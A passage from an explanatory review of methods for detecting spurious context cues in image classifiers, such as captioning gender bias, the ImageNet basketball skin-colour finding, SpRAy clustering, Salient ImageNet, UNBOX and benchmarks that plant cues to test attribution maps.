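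If the probabilities for a picture of a woman are 0.5 for "woman", 0.2 for "man" and 0.3 for "person", the second penalty is only 0.4. The model can therefore assign some probability to a neutral word without increasing the penalty much.

Equalizer used the wrong gender word for only 13.0% of the women, and its error rate for men barely changed, at 4.6%. Its rate of correct gender words rose from 46.3% to 57.4% for women but fell from 75.1% to 59.0% for men, because it used neutral words more often. About half of the peaks in its explanation maps still fell outside the person, so the lower error rate does not show that the model stopped using context.

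### Skin colour and the basketball class

A map can also peak on the person when the model uses the wrong feature. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and it relied on faces and hairstyles, which are part of the person's appearance rather than the surroundings. The test in the captioning study would have counted highlights on those features as successes.

Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, found a similar problem in ImageNet's "basketball" class. The label refers to the ball, so here a person's appearance may affect whether a network reports an object. They first looked for typical pictures of the class (prototypes) and untypical ones (criticisms) by changing each picture in tiny steps, each calculated to push the network towards a mistake. Prototypes were pictures that kept the right label after ten steps, and criticisms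 were those that lost it after one.

| Basketball pictures | At least one Black person | At least one white person |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 53% | 55% |
| Prototypes | 78% | 44% |
| Criticisms | 20% | 90% |

The training pictures were balanced, but those the network classified most securely were not. Stock and Cisse then collected pairs of photographs from the internet whose main visible difference was skin colour. A ResNet-101 labelled every picture of a Black person as "basketball" and gave the matching pictures other labels.

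They say the cause is unclear but suggest that Black people may be more common in basketball pictures than in ImageNet's other classes. If, for illustration, Black people appeared in 2% of pictures from the other classes and white people in 20%, a Black person would be about 26 times as common in basketball pictures as elsewhere, and a white person less than three times as common. Balancing the numbers of Black and white people within one class would not remove this difference.

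The paired photographs are the best evidence because they come closest to changing only skin colour. But there are few of them, and because they are found photographs, they also differ in clothing, pose and framing. The prototypes come from a small selection and also differ in more than skin colour. For example, if Black players appeared more often in close-ups of professional games, those pictures might be harder to disrupt for reasons unrelated to skin colour.

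Stock and Cisse also applied LIME to a correctly classified basketball picture. They say the most important superpixels show the player's jersey and skin, so both explanations remain possible.

### What a highlight on a person leaves open

Four hypothetical skateboard classifiers each add 2 points to the score for a different property of the rider. One responds to any person, one to a crouching pose, one to sports clothing and one to a particular skin colour. If the rider in a photograph has all four properties, the region containing the rider adds 2 points to every classifier's score. An attribution map that gives the rider a single number would be identical for all four classifiers.

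A finer map would help only a little. It could separate the face from the clothes, but the pixels that show skin colour also show the shape of an arm, and a pose is the arrangement of the whole body. Controlled edits can separate these properties because they change one and keep the others. The table shows whether each edit would lower the score if only one property mattered.

| Edit | Presence matters | Pose matters | Clothing matters | Skin colour matters |
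|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the rider and fill in the background | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change the pose only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Change the clothing only | No | No | Yes | No |
| Change the skin colour only | No | No | No | Yes |

Hendricks and colleagues covered the whole person during training, which corresponds roughly to the first row. The basketball pairs approximate the last row with natural photographs. For the doctors and nurses, the equivalent would be to change only the hairstyle, and then only the white coat.

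Some of these properties may be redundant in a real classifier, so testing them in combination is safer. Testing every combination of two poses, two sets of clothing and two skin colours takes eight pictures. The edits also need controls. Changing skin colour alters the brightness of part of the picture, so a similar brightness change to the clothes would show whether the network is responding to skin or just to contrast.

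### Overlap between maps of faces

Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, developed a measure of how closely two maps agree and used it to look for gender cues in face classifiers. They first scaled each map so that its values added up to 1. The overlap between maps A and B is then

Σᵢ AᵢBᵢ / Σᵢ ((Aᵢ + Bᵢ) / 2)²

which is 1 if the maps are identical and 0 if they share no area. For two maps of only two cells, with values of 0.75 and 0.25 in one and 0.25 and 0.75 in the other, the result is 0.375 / 0.5 = 0.75. Even maps with opposite peaks can therefore get a fairly high score, so comparing scores is more informative than reading one in isolation.

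The measure was checked on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water. As the background went from uninformative to perfectly predictive in training, the overlap between the map and the bird's outline fell from 0.72 to 0.42, and accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background fell from 81% to 21%.

Serianni and colleagues then used CelebA, a set of celebrity faces with yes-or-no labels for 40 attributes, including "Wearing Lipstick", "Eyeglasses" and "Male". The gender label is binary, and they note that its standard is unclear. They trained ResNet-50 networks on these labels and compared the Grad-CAM map for each attribute with the map for "Male" on the same face.

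The overlap ranged from 0.63 for black hair to 0.94 for lipstick. The map for lipstick covered the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth, much like the map for "Male", although a classifier could detect lipstick from the mouth alone. The predictions for lipstick and "Male" had a correlation of −0.88. These results suggest that the networks partly used general gender cues to predict lipstick.

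The overlap for moustaches was 0.94 on faces labelled not male, but 0.84 on men with a moustache and 0.82 on men without one. This would make sense if the networks ruled out a moustache mainly from signs that the face was not male, and relied on more specific evidence for men.

Two predictions can have highly overlapping maps without relying on the same features. The maps for eyeglasses and "Male" had an overlap of 0.86, although the two predictions had a correlation of only 0.26. The researchers then trained separate networks on faces with and without glasses. The map for "Male" lay mainly on the eyes in faces without glasses and on the mouth in faces with them. They concluded that the original networks had used different features in the same place, one set to detect glasses and another to predict gender. The overlap measure could not distinguish these features because the maps record only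 location, not colour, shape or texture.

Blond and wavy hair correlated similarly with "Male" (−0.35 and −0.38), but their overlap scores were 0.72 and 0.65. When the researchers varied how strongly each attribute correlated with gender in the training data, the overlap for wavy hair rose and fell with that correlation, while the overlap for blond hair showed no clear trend.

Blond hair may be linked to gender through something that CelebA does not label. Earlier work on the dataset points to hair length as one candidate. Changing the hair length in photographs while keeping the colour the same would test this directly.

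## Finding recurring context cues across a dataset

The overlap scores for faces were averages over many maps, because one map describes only one photograph. If a map for "horse" is bright on a copyright tag, the classifier may rely on such tags regularly, or the photograph may be unusual. Even when the map is bright on the horse, the classifier may still rely on tags, and this photograph may not have one. As Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, a classifier can depend on a spurious cue and still produce sensible maps for every picture without that cue.

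The number of maps to inspect depends on how common the cue is. The horse tag appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures, so someone who looked at ten randomly chosen maps would have an 11% chance of never seeing it. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes 14 maps. For a cue in 2% of the pictures, it takes 149. These counts are for a single class. The maps support a conclusion about the model when the same pattern recurs in a known share of the pictures and changing the cue changes the predictions.

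### Spectral relevance analysis

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to sort large numbers of maps. For one class, it has five steps:

1. Compute a relevance map for every photograph with layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size, which speeds up the rest and makes the statistics more manageable.
3. Build a similarity graph, in which each map is a point and the link between two points has a weight that measures how alike the two maps are.
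4. Divide the graph into clusters of similar maps.
5. Look at the maps and photographs in each cluster and work out what the classifier was using.

A common formula for the weight between maps hᵢ and hⱼ is

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical maps and falls towards 0 as they differ, at a rate set by σ. The fourth step uses the matrix L = I − D⁻¹S, where S contains the weights and D contains each map's total weight on its diagonal. The eigenvalues of L indicate how many clusters there are.

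Suppose two "skateboard" maps are bright on the board and two are bright on the rider. The weight is 0.9 between maps of the same kind and 0.1 between maps of different kinds. If we leave out each map's similarity to itself, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.36, 1.82 and 1.82. The large jump after the second eigenvalue, called an eigengap, suggests two clusters. The eigenvector for 0.36 has one value for both board maps and the opposite value for both rider maps, so it also shows which cluster each map belongs to. With thousands of maps, a standard clustering algorithm groups them by their entries in the first few eigenvectors.

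The analysis produced four clusters for the Fisher classifier's horse pictures. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other parts of the riding scene. The remaining two contained the copyright tag, one in portrait-format and the other in landscape-format pictures.

The neural network did not rely on the tag, but it did use the padded borders in aeroplane pictures. The researchers had missed this when they inspected its maps for all 20 classes by eye. SpRAy showed large eigengaps for "aeroplane", and one of the clusters led them to the borders.

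The two clusters for one tag show a weakness of SpRAy. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, point out that it compares where the relevance lies, not what is there. A watermark that appears in different corners of different images would probably be split across several clusters, each smaller and easier to overlook.

### Cues that share the same pixels

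Two cues can also lie in the same place. If one hospital's tissue images have a purple tint, the tint covers the same pixels as the cells. A pixel map may then look the same whether the network uses the tint or the cells, and clustering such maps would not reveal which one it uses.

SpRAy can instead use attributions from a deeper layer, where each position has many features. Suppose the rider's region adds 2 points to the skateboard score in two photographs, through a pose feature in one and a clothing feature in the other. Both pixel maps have a total of 2 there, but the deeper layer's attributions are (2, 0) and (0, 2), so the photographs can fall into different clusters. This works only if the network has separate features for the two cues. The deeper attributions also can't be viewed as a heatmap, so someone has to compare the photographs in a cluster and guess what they have in common.

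Delzer and Bender usually got the clearest clusters from the last or second-to-last layer before the output, but a layer nearer the input worked better when the cue was just the brightness of the background. Finding the right layer took a lot of trial and error.

### How well clusters recover a known cue

Delzer and Bender measured how accurately SpRAy identifies images that contain a cue. They built sets of 1,000 images in which a cue almost always appeared with one of two classes. In one set, most smiling faces had a bold watermark and most unsmiling faces had a faint one, with 10 exceptions in each class. They trained a ResNet-18 on each set and used SpRAy to look for the exceptions.

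| Exceptions to the usual pattern | True number | Number SpRAy identified | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark square on a dark background | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bright square on a bright background | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Unsmiling face with a bold watermark | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| Smiling face with a faint watermark | 10 | 12 | 7 |

The squares images are synthetic and contain almost nothing else. Only some of the results were usable on tissue images, where the cue was the hospital's tint, and none were usable on faces labelled blond or not blond, where the cue was gender.

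Even these figures took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers plotted the maps in two dimensions under many settings and outlined the clusters by hand. They also knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could repeat the results. But the test conditions made clusters hard to find. Each class had only 10 exceptions, which may have been too few to form a cluster, and the watermark varied continuously in strength, whereas the horse tag was either present or absent.

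When the method failed, it sometimes grouped images by an unintended cue. The tissue images formed a cluster around a black bar that covered part of a few pictures, and the blond faces grouped by background colour. Delzer and Bender treat these cues as distractions, but someone auditing a model would want the method to find unexpected cues. The black bar appeared in only one class, so the network may have used it, but there were no labels to check this.

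### Adding up attribution by named segment

Hinns and Martens avoid the problem of position by grouping attribution by the name of what it falls on. A segmentation model first outlines parts of the picture and labels them. For each segment, a Segment Attribution Table then lists the average attribution per pixel:

āᵢ = (sum of the attribution in segment i) / (number of pixels in segment i)

One picture from their watermark experiment gave the following values, among others.

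| Segment | Average attribution | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 0.0086 | 1 |
| Head | 0.0057 | 2 |
| Eyes | 0.0049 | 3 |
| Stripes | 0.0032 | 4 |
| Ears | 0.0021 | 5 |
| Mane | 0.0004 | 6 |

The method summarises many pictures by averaging the values or ranks for each name, so a watermark counts as the same thing whichever corner it appears in.

Averaging per pixel favours small segments, as the outside-inside ratio did. The watermark comes first in the table, but if it covered 500 pixels and the head 10,000, their totals would be 4.3 and 57. The ranking also ignores the sign of the average, so a highly ranked segment may have counted for or against the class. A segment whose positive and negative values cancel ranks near the bottom.

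In the watermark experiment, Hinns and Martens trained networks to tell horses from zebras and watermarked varying proportions of the zebra training pictures. They then computed tables for test pictures that all had watermarks. The next table gives the watermark's average rank among 12 segments, where 1 is the highest.

| Zebra training pictures with a watermark | Average rank of the watermark |
|---|---|
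| 0% | 9.50 |
| 10% | 9.74 |
| 15% | 4.98 |
| 20% | 3.88 |
| 25% | 2.27 |
| 50% | 1.92 |

When 25% of the zebra training pictures had a watermark, adding watermarks to the test pictures changed accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points, so the tables revealed the problem earlier than accuracy did. When every zebra training picture had one, accuracy changed by 50 points because the network had learned only the watermark. The threshold of about 15% is less certain because the researchers appear to have trained one network for each proportion, and the jump might have occurred at a different proportion in another training run.

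In a second experiment, Hinns and Martens used photographs of actions that nearly always take place in the same surroundings, such as climbing on rock and diving under water. They compared a network trained on these photographs with one also trained on some pictures with other surroundings. For each network, they ranked the segments for three actions. The second network gave people more weight for all three actions, but the person came first in only one of the six rankings.

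The tables can include only the parts of an image that the segmentation model finds. In the watermark experiment, the researchers gave the model a list of names that included "watermark". The model can also choose its own names, but the experiment does not show that it would have identified the watermark that way. In a related test on 100 zebra photographs, the model found stripes in 85 and a body in only 20. One version of the summary ranks missing segments last, so a part of the picture can appear unimportant because the model missed it.

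### Sorting neurons into core and spurious

A researcher can start with the network's own features instead of collecting maps and looking for patterns. If a feature in the last hidden layer responds to flowers and has a large positive weight for "vase", that is evidence that the network uses flowers as a cue for "vase" across many pictures. Singla and Feizi (2021) used this approach in *Salient ImageNet* to build the dataset that the flag and flame examples came from.

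They used a ResNet-50 that had learned to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. The features of such robust networks tend to be easier for people to interpret. For class i and feature j, they computed

importance = wᵢⱼ × (average of feature j over the pictures that the network assigns to class i)

and kept the five most important of the 2,048 features for each class. An earlier method had chosen features associated with the network's mistakes. That would miss a spurious cue that helps the network get every picture right.

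Five workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged each feature. They saw the five pictures that activated it most, with heatmaps, and versions of the pictures altered to activate it further. The altered versions helped where a heatmap was ambiguous. One heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered picture showed that the feature responded to the wires. The workers decided whether the feature showed the main object, a separate object or the background. The feature counted as core if most chose the main object, and as spurious if most chose one of the other two.

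Of 1,160 features in 232 classes, 160 were spurious, and they affected 93 classes. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the labels to all 1,000 classes. It reports that 630 of 5,000 features were spurious. At least one feature was spurious in 357 classes, and all five were spurious in 15 classes.

To extend each judgement to more pictures, Singla and Feizi took the 65 training pictures with the highest activation for each class and feature, and used the feature's heatmap as a rough mask. Workers in a second study found that the heatmaps still showed the same thing for 95% of the features. In the extension to 1,000 classes, the rate was 96.5% for core features but 86.8% for spurious ones, so the masks for context are less reliable than those for objects.

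To test whether other networks relied on these regions, Singla and Feizi added random noise to the masked area and measured how much accuracy fell. For the class "drake", a male duck, noise on any spurious region lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any core region lowered it by less than 5%. Averaged over classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core ones.

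Singla and Feizi conclude that none of the networks clearly distinguishes the object from its context, but this may be too strong. Noise can disrupt a network in ways unrelated to the missing information, as with the grey patches on the freight car. The heatmaps come from the last layers, where evidence from the object can leak into the background cells. If a mask for the surroundings includes part of the duck, adding noise there corrupts both the duck and its surroundings.

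### Testing the cue without the object

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) objects that the noise test does not show whether a cue is harmful. The paper calls a spurious cue harmful if it is enough to make the network predict the class when the object is absent. For example, a bird feeder is a harmful cue if the network labels a feeder with no bird "hummingbird".

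Their method also breaks the class score into contributions from the last hidden layer, but it looks for contributions that vary between a class's training pictures. Suppose the bird contributes 5 points to the score in every hummingbird picture, and a feeder contributes another 4 in 15% of them. The feeder's average contribution is only 0.6, so a ranking by average importance could leave it out. But the feeder accounts for all the variation between the pictures, so principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, would pick it out first. In ImageNet, a feeder was visible in 15% of the hummingbird training pictures, and it appeared as the second component.

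For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components with the most variation. Starting from a plain grey image, they changed the pixels to increase each component, then kept the ten components whose images made the network most confident of the class. If an image showed a feeder and no bird, the feeder alone was probably enough for the network to predict the bird's class. One researcher looked at these images, along with training pictures and heatmaps, and marked 337 components as spurious. A second person checked them and kept 322, in 233 classes. The first round took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total.

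As a test, the researchers searched the web for real photographs that contained the cue but not the object, and four ImageNet networks classified them as the object. The networks sometimes did this even when the picture showed another class. For example, they labelled bees on a feeder "hummingbird". The classes "fireboat" and "fountain" share a cue, a jet of water, which favours "fireboat" because it is more common in that class's training pictures.

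This is stronger evidence than noise because the pictures are unedited. But the researchers used the components to find the pictures, so it does not show how often the errors would occur in ordinary use. The definition is also narrow, because a cue could raise many scores substantially without ever being enough by itself. In the toy classifier, a person alone scores 3, which makes the person a harmful cue only if no other class scores higher.

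The components also provide a correction that needs no retraining. It removes the positive part of each spurious component from the class score:

corrected score = score − Σ max(αₗ, 0)

where αₗ is the contribution of spurious component l, measured from the class average. In the hummingbird example, the feeder's contribution is 4 − 0.6 = 3.4 when a feeder is present. The correction lowers the score of an empty feeder from 4 to 0.6 and that of a bird at a feeder from 9 to 5.6. A bird without a feeder keeps its score of 5. Neuhaus and colleagues report that this reduced reliance on the cues in other networks too, including transformers, with a negligible effect on ordinary accuracy.

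### Searching with words

Companies often offer classifiers as online services that return only probabilities. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, developed a method for this situation. It searches for words that lead to a high probability for a chosen class:

1. Start with a description such as "a picture of a random object".
2. Turn the description into an image with a generator.
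3. Send the image to the classifier and record the probability of the chosen class.
4. Have one language model suggest changes, based on whether the probability is rising and how far it still has to go, and a second one rewrite the description.
5. Repeat for up to 1,000 rounds.

The method also takes individual words from the successful descriptions, generates an image from each word alone, and keeps the five that score highest. For "snorkel", a ResNet-50 often responded to water, waves and sea animals even without a snorkel in the image. For "space bar", a vision transformer responded to scenes of typing whether or not the key was visible.

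These examples are suggestive, but the image generator has also learned which things tend to appear together. A prompt for waves may produce a swimmer with a snorkel, just as a prompt for a railway track may produce a train. Checking the generated images for the object itself would settle individual cases.

Carnemolla and colleagues also compared the words with the class names. The similarity was 0.64 for the ResNet-50 and 0.49 for the transformer, compared with 0.03 for random words. A rival method with access to the network and to images scored 0.77 and 0.27, respectively. As the researchers acknowledge, similarity to the class name is a poor measure of success at finding context cues, because a correct description of a network that relies on water to recognize snorkels should not resemble the word "snorkel".

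Tests on datasets with a known cue are more useful. For Waterbirds, the search started from "a picture of a bird", and a second model described the generated images that scored well. The typical words included "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds. The researchers used these words to sort the training pictures into groups, then retrained the classifier with extra weight on the groups where it did badly. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 62.6% to 88.6%, close to the 89.9% that the same training achieved with true group labels. Finding the words required only output probabilities, but retraining required the training pictures and control of the model, which a customer of an online service would not have.

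### Requirements and blind spots

None of these methods requires people to draw object masks. The table compares their other requirements. The number of judgements for Salient ImageNet and the computing time for UNBOX were calculated from the published settings.

| Method | Access and data | Human work | Cues it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpRAy | Network internals and many images per class | Adjusting settings and interpreting clusters | Cues that change position, or rare cues in complex images |
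| Segment Attribution Tables | Any kind of attribution map and a segmentation model | Choosing segment names for each class | Anything the segmentation model does not name or find |
| Salient ImageNet | A robust network and labelled training images | About 25,000 judgements for 1,000 classes | Cues outside the top five features, or without a location, such as gender |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | A robust network and labelled training images | About 13 hours for 1,000 classes, plus a second check | Cues that cannot trigger the class alone |
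| UNBOX | Output probabilities, an image generator and language models | Reading a few words per class | Textures and shapes that are hard to put into words |

UNBOX saves human time but uses a lot of computing. Each round takes about 15 seconds on two high-end graphics processors, so a class that needs all 1,000 rounds takes over four hours. UNBOX failed on "howler monkey", among other classes, where the likely cue was the texture of dense foliage. The method of Neuhaus and colleagues would be more likely to find such a cue, because a person can recognise a texture in a picture without having a word for it.

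### From finding a cue to correcting it

Delzer and Bender also compared ways of making a network rely less on a cue once someone has found it. The table covers three of the five methods they tested:

- Last-layer retraining uses equal numbers of pictures with and without the cue from each class.
- The sensitivity penalty estimates the direction in which the cue changes the network's features, then trains the network to respond less to changes in that direction.
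- Counterfactual training edits each picture until the network changes its answer. If a teacher says that the true class has not changed, the edited picture joins the training set with its original label.

The first two require labels showing which pictures contain the cue, which SpRAy can supply. The figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over the four combinations of class and cue. In the microscope images of follicles, the class is the stage of development and the cue is size. In this version of the tissue images, only one class was strongly tied to a hospital.

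| Images | Uncorrected | Last layer, true labels | Penalty, true labels | Penalty, SpRAy labels | Counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 52.1 | 79.6 | 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Smiling faces | 51.3 | 57.5 | 68.7 | 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Tissue | 75.4 | 81.8 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.8 | 68.8 | 83.9 |

The penalty did worse with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones on faces and follicles, probably because some of SpRAy's labels were wrong. On squares, it did better with SpRAy's labels, even though they were slightly imperfect, which suggests that chance plays a large part. In most of the datasets, the researchers had only two pictures of each rare combination for choosing the settings.

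Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage for a similar reason. Except on the follicle data, it had only eight pictures per combination, and the network usually classified all of them correctly already. The method's developers recommend using pictures that the network has not trained on, but Delzer and Bender used only the original training set so that every method had the same data.

Counterfactual training had the highest average accuracy on six of the nine datasets when the other methods used true labels. Bender is also one of the method's developers. The comparison gave the method a valuable resource, a teacher network trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert. A real expert would have to judge up to 4,000 edits, four for each of 1,000 pictures, while labelling every original picture for the cue would take only 1,000 judgements.

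## Testing whether explanations reveal reliance on context

Several methods for finding cues across a dataset start from attribution maps, so errors in the maps can make these methods identify the wrong cues. Comparing each map with an object mask, as the localisation contests did, doesn't show whether the map is correct. If a classifier recognises skateboards only by their riders, a correct map would highlight the riders and get the lowest possible score.

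Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, distinguish plausible explanations, which match human judgement, from faithful ones, which match what the model does. Agreement with people supports only plausibility. They also see problems with two tests that need no mask:

- Some researchers remove the highlighted pixels and measure the change in the output. If either of two cues is enough, removing one changes nothing, and the test wrongly dismisses it.
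- Others retrain the network without the highlighted pixels and measure its accuracy. The new network may do just as well with a different cue, even though the original relied on the one they removed.

A more direct test is to plant a cue in the training pictures, confirm that the network relies on it, and check whether the map shows it.

### Planting a cue

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) built a benchmark called BAM by pasting ten kinds of object from COCO onto ten kinds of scene to make 100,000 pictures. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene. The table gives the accuracy of both.

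| Test pictures | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object on its scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so each network depended almost entirely on its own part of the picture. For a dog pasted into a bedroom, the dog should therefore receive much more attribution in the object network's map than in the scene network's. Among the methods that produce maps, Grad-CAM showed the largest contrast. TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept defined by example pictures affects a class, did slightly better than Grad-CAM.

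Yang and Kim also varied how useful a context cue was. They trained networks to classify ten kinds of scene, with a dog in every bamboo forest picture and dogs in anywhere from none to all of the other nine kinds. Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14–21 percentage points when dogs appeared in up to six kinds of scene, and by at most 2 points when they appeared in seven or more. Grad-CAM's attribution to the dog followed this pattern closely. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the earlier randomisation tests, showed the dog's edges whether or not the dog mattered.

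A third test checked whether methods highlight an object that barely affects the network's scores. Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until the scores were nearly the same with and without it. In over 80% of pictures, most methods still gave the area much more attribution when the dog was there. The exceptions were Grad-CAM and the plain gradient. However, unchanged scores don't prove that every part of the dog was irrelevant. The head might raise a score by 3 and the legs lower it by 3, and because Yang and Kim counted only positive attribution, a correct map would then show the head.

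Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, used a cue that was present in every picture. They pasted all birds onto sky and all dogs onto bamboo forest. The trained network then classified 97% of the backgrounds correctly when they contained no animal. The researchers compared maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that lay entirely on the background. They measured structural similarity, which is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.1.

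They also tried a second ideal map, weighted by each method's own attribution for the background without the animal. All 15 methods now scored at least 0.78, and one of the two variants rose from 0.075 to 0.98. This comparison is lenient because it partly compares each method with itself.

A more basic problem is that a network Zhou and colleagues trained on the same pictures could also classify the animals accurately without the backgrounds. The 97% result shows that the background was enough, but the network may still have used the animal, so a map that highlights the bird may be correct.

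### Making the cue unavoidable

Zhou and colleagues solved this by making the original picture useless for the task. They collected photographs of similar bird species and replaced the species labels with the results of coin flips. Then they added an artefact, such as a watermark or a change of hue, to every picture in one of the two new classes. Without the artefact, no network can expect to get more than 50% right on new pictures, so a network that reaches 95% must be using it.

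They trained 100 networks, of which 70% passed that mark, and measured

share on the artefact = (absolute attribution inside the altered region) / (total absolute attribution)

which should be close to 100%. SHAP came closest, with an average of 69%. Since the altered region covered 40% of the picture on average, a random map would have scored about 40%. Gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME did worse.

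The region has to include every place where an artefact could appear, because the artefact's absence is also informative. If only one class has a watermark in the corner, a corner without one is evidence for the other class. The methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that networks detect the mark and otherwise predict the unmarked class, and that methods such as LIME can easily hide a mark but can't easily create one.

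In a further experiment, they kept the original label with probability r instead of flipping a coin, so that the bird was useful again. Here the right share is no longer 100%, but Shapley values give a lower limit. For a perfect network, the artefact alone gives an accuracy of 1, the bird alone gives at most r, and guessing gives 0.5. Averaging the two orders of arrival and dividing by the total gain of 0.5, the artefact's share is at least

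[½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − r)] / 0.5 = 1.5 − r

At r = 0.8, the artefact should receive at least 70% of the credit. SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell as r rose, as expected, but even SHAP showed no such trend for the other artefacts. The 70% minimum is based on dividing credit for accuracy across a dataset, whereas a map divides credit for a single prediction. A mismatch is therefore weaker evidence against a method than a low share for the artefact at r = 0.5.

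All of these tests use artificial pictures. *AttributionLab* (2023), which is fully synthetic, acknowledges that such settings look primitive but defends them as a controlled laboratory. Yang and Kim similarly argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. Passing an easy test proves less, so Zhou and colleagues recommend training a network that must use a known cue and checking that the chosen method finds that cue before applying the method to the real network.

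### Suspected and unknown cues

In the tests described so far, the researchers knew which cue to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations also help someone who doesn't know about the cue. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dog breeds, and added one of three cues to a single class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

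To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as reliant if more than 85% of the predictions switched to the class with the cue, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class. The scores in the table again measure structural similarity, here between maps of tagged pictures and an ideal map that shows only the tag.

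| Method | Hands, reliant network | Hands, normal network | Dogs, reliant network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps of the reliant networks showed the tag, but the maps of normal networks often resembled the ideal map almost as closely. For dogs, the gradient's score was higher when the network ignored the tag. A bright tag is therefore weak evidence of reliance unless a network known to ignore the tag produces a clearly different map. The similarity measure may cause part of the problem, because two mostly dark images can look similar even when their bright spots differ.

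None of the methods reliably revealed the classifier's reliance on the blurred background, even to someone looking for it. Blur changes how the background looks without adding an object for an explanation to highlight.

For the unknown case, the researchers assumed that the available pictures did not contain the cue. They compared maps of the same untagged picture for a network that relied on the cue and a normal network. On hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.35–0.39 for three of the methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. The researchers' rule of thumb treats 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, so the three methods did produce different maps for the two networks. But someone auditing a single network has no second network to compare it with, and a difference between two maps of an untagged hand doesn't show that the cue is a tag.

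*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from networks that rely on a hidden cue with those from networks that don't, and concludes that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. The two studies reach different conclusions about how much information the explanations contain. To use that information, an auditor would still need a comparable network that doesn't rely on the cue, or some other way of knowing what a normal explanation looks like.

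### A cue that the test picture lacks

A classifier can make a mistake because a cue it relies on is absent. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows, with a red square in the bottom right corner of the training pictures of sheep. The test pictures had no square, and the network often labelled sheep as cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep.

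The map may be correct, since the sheep may well be the part of the picture that supported "cow". A feature that responds to red squares adds nothing to a Grad-CAM map when there is no square, so the map cannot show that the network would probably have answered "sheep" if the square had been there. A gradient map could in principle be bright in the empty corner, as in the earlier example of absent water, but a viewer would have little reason to think of a red square.

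Bacha and George looked for the cue in the training pictures instead. They compared the changes in the network's weights that would reduce its error on a training picture with those that would reduce its error on the test picture:

influence = cosine of the angle between the two changes

A value near 1 means that learning from the training picture would also improve the prediction for the test picture. The gradient of this value with respect to the training picture's pixels gives a map of the training picture. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training pictures were sheep with red squares, and the map highlighted the square.

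The evidence for this case is one published example. In a larger test on small images of dogs, ships and cars, the researchers added a coloured square to between 0% and 100% of the dog training pictures. As the proportion rose, more of the maps' brightest pixels fell on the square. But the test pictures were ships with the square added, so the result doesn't measure how well the method finds an absent cue.

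Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 results are less encouraging about using training pictures. They ranked the pictures with influence functions, a different kind of formula, and found the ranking useful only if the tester already knew the cue and chose test pictures that contained it. Bacha and George also tried influence functions and found that these tended to return odd or outlying pictures.

Zero attribution can mislead even when a cue is present. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for a class of methods that includes integrated gradients, zero attribution does not guarantee that the output is insensitive to the input. For example, the score 4x(1 − x) is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients therefore assigns zero attribution to an input of 1, although lowering the input to 0.5 would raise the score to 1.

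### Context share on a black background

Ordinary photographs have no planted cue, so the correct attribution is unknown, but researchers can still measure how much of a map's attribution falls on the object and how much on its context. In *Lost in Context*, Adhikari and Mopuri (2024) applied Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and three related methods to ImageNet-9 pictures with swapped backgrounds. They calculated each map's context share, the fraction of its attribution outside the object mask.

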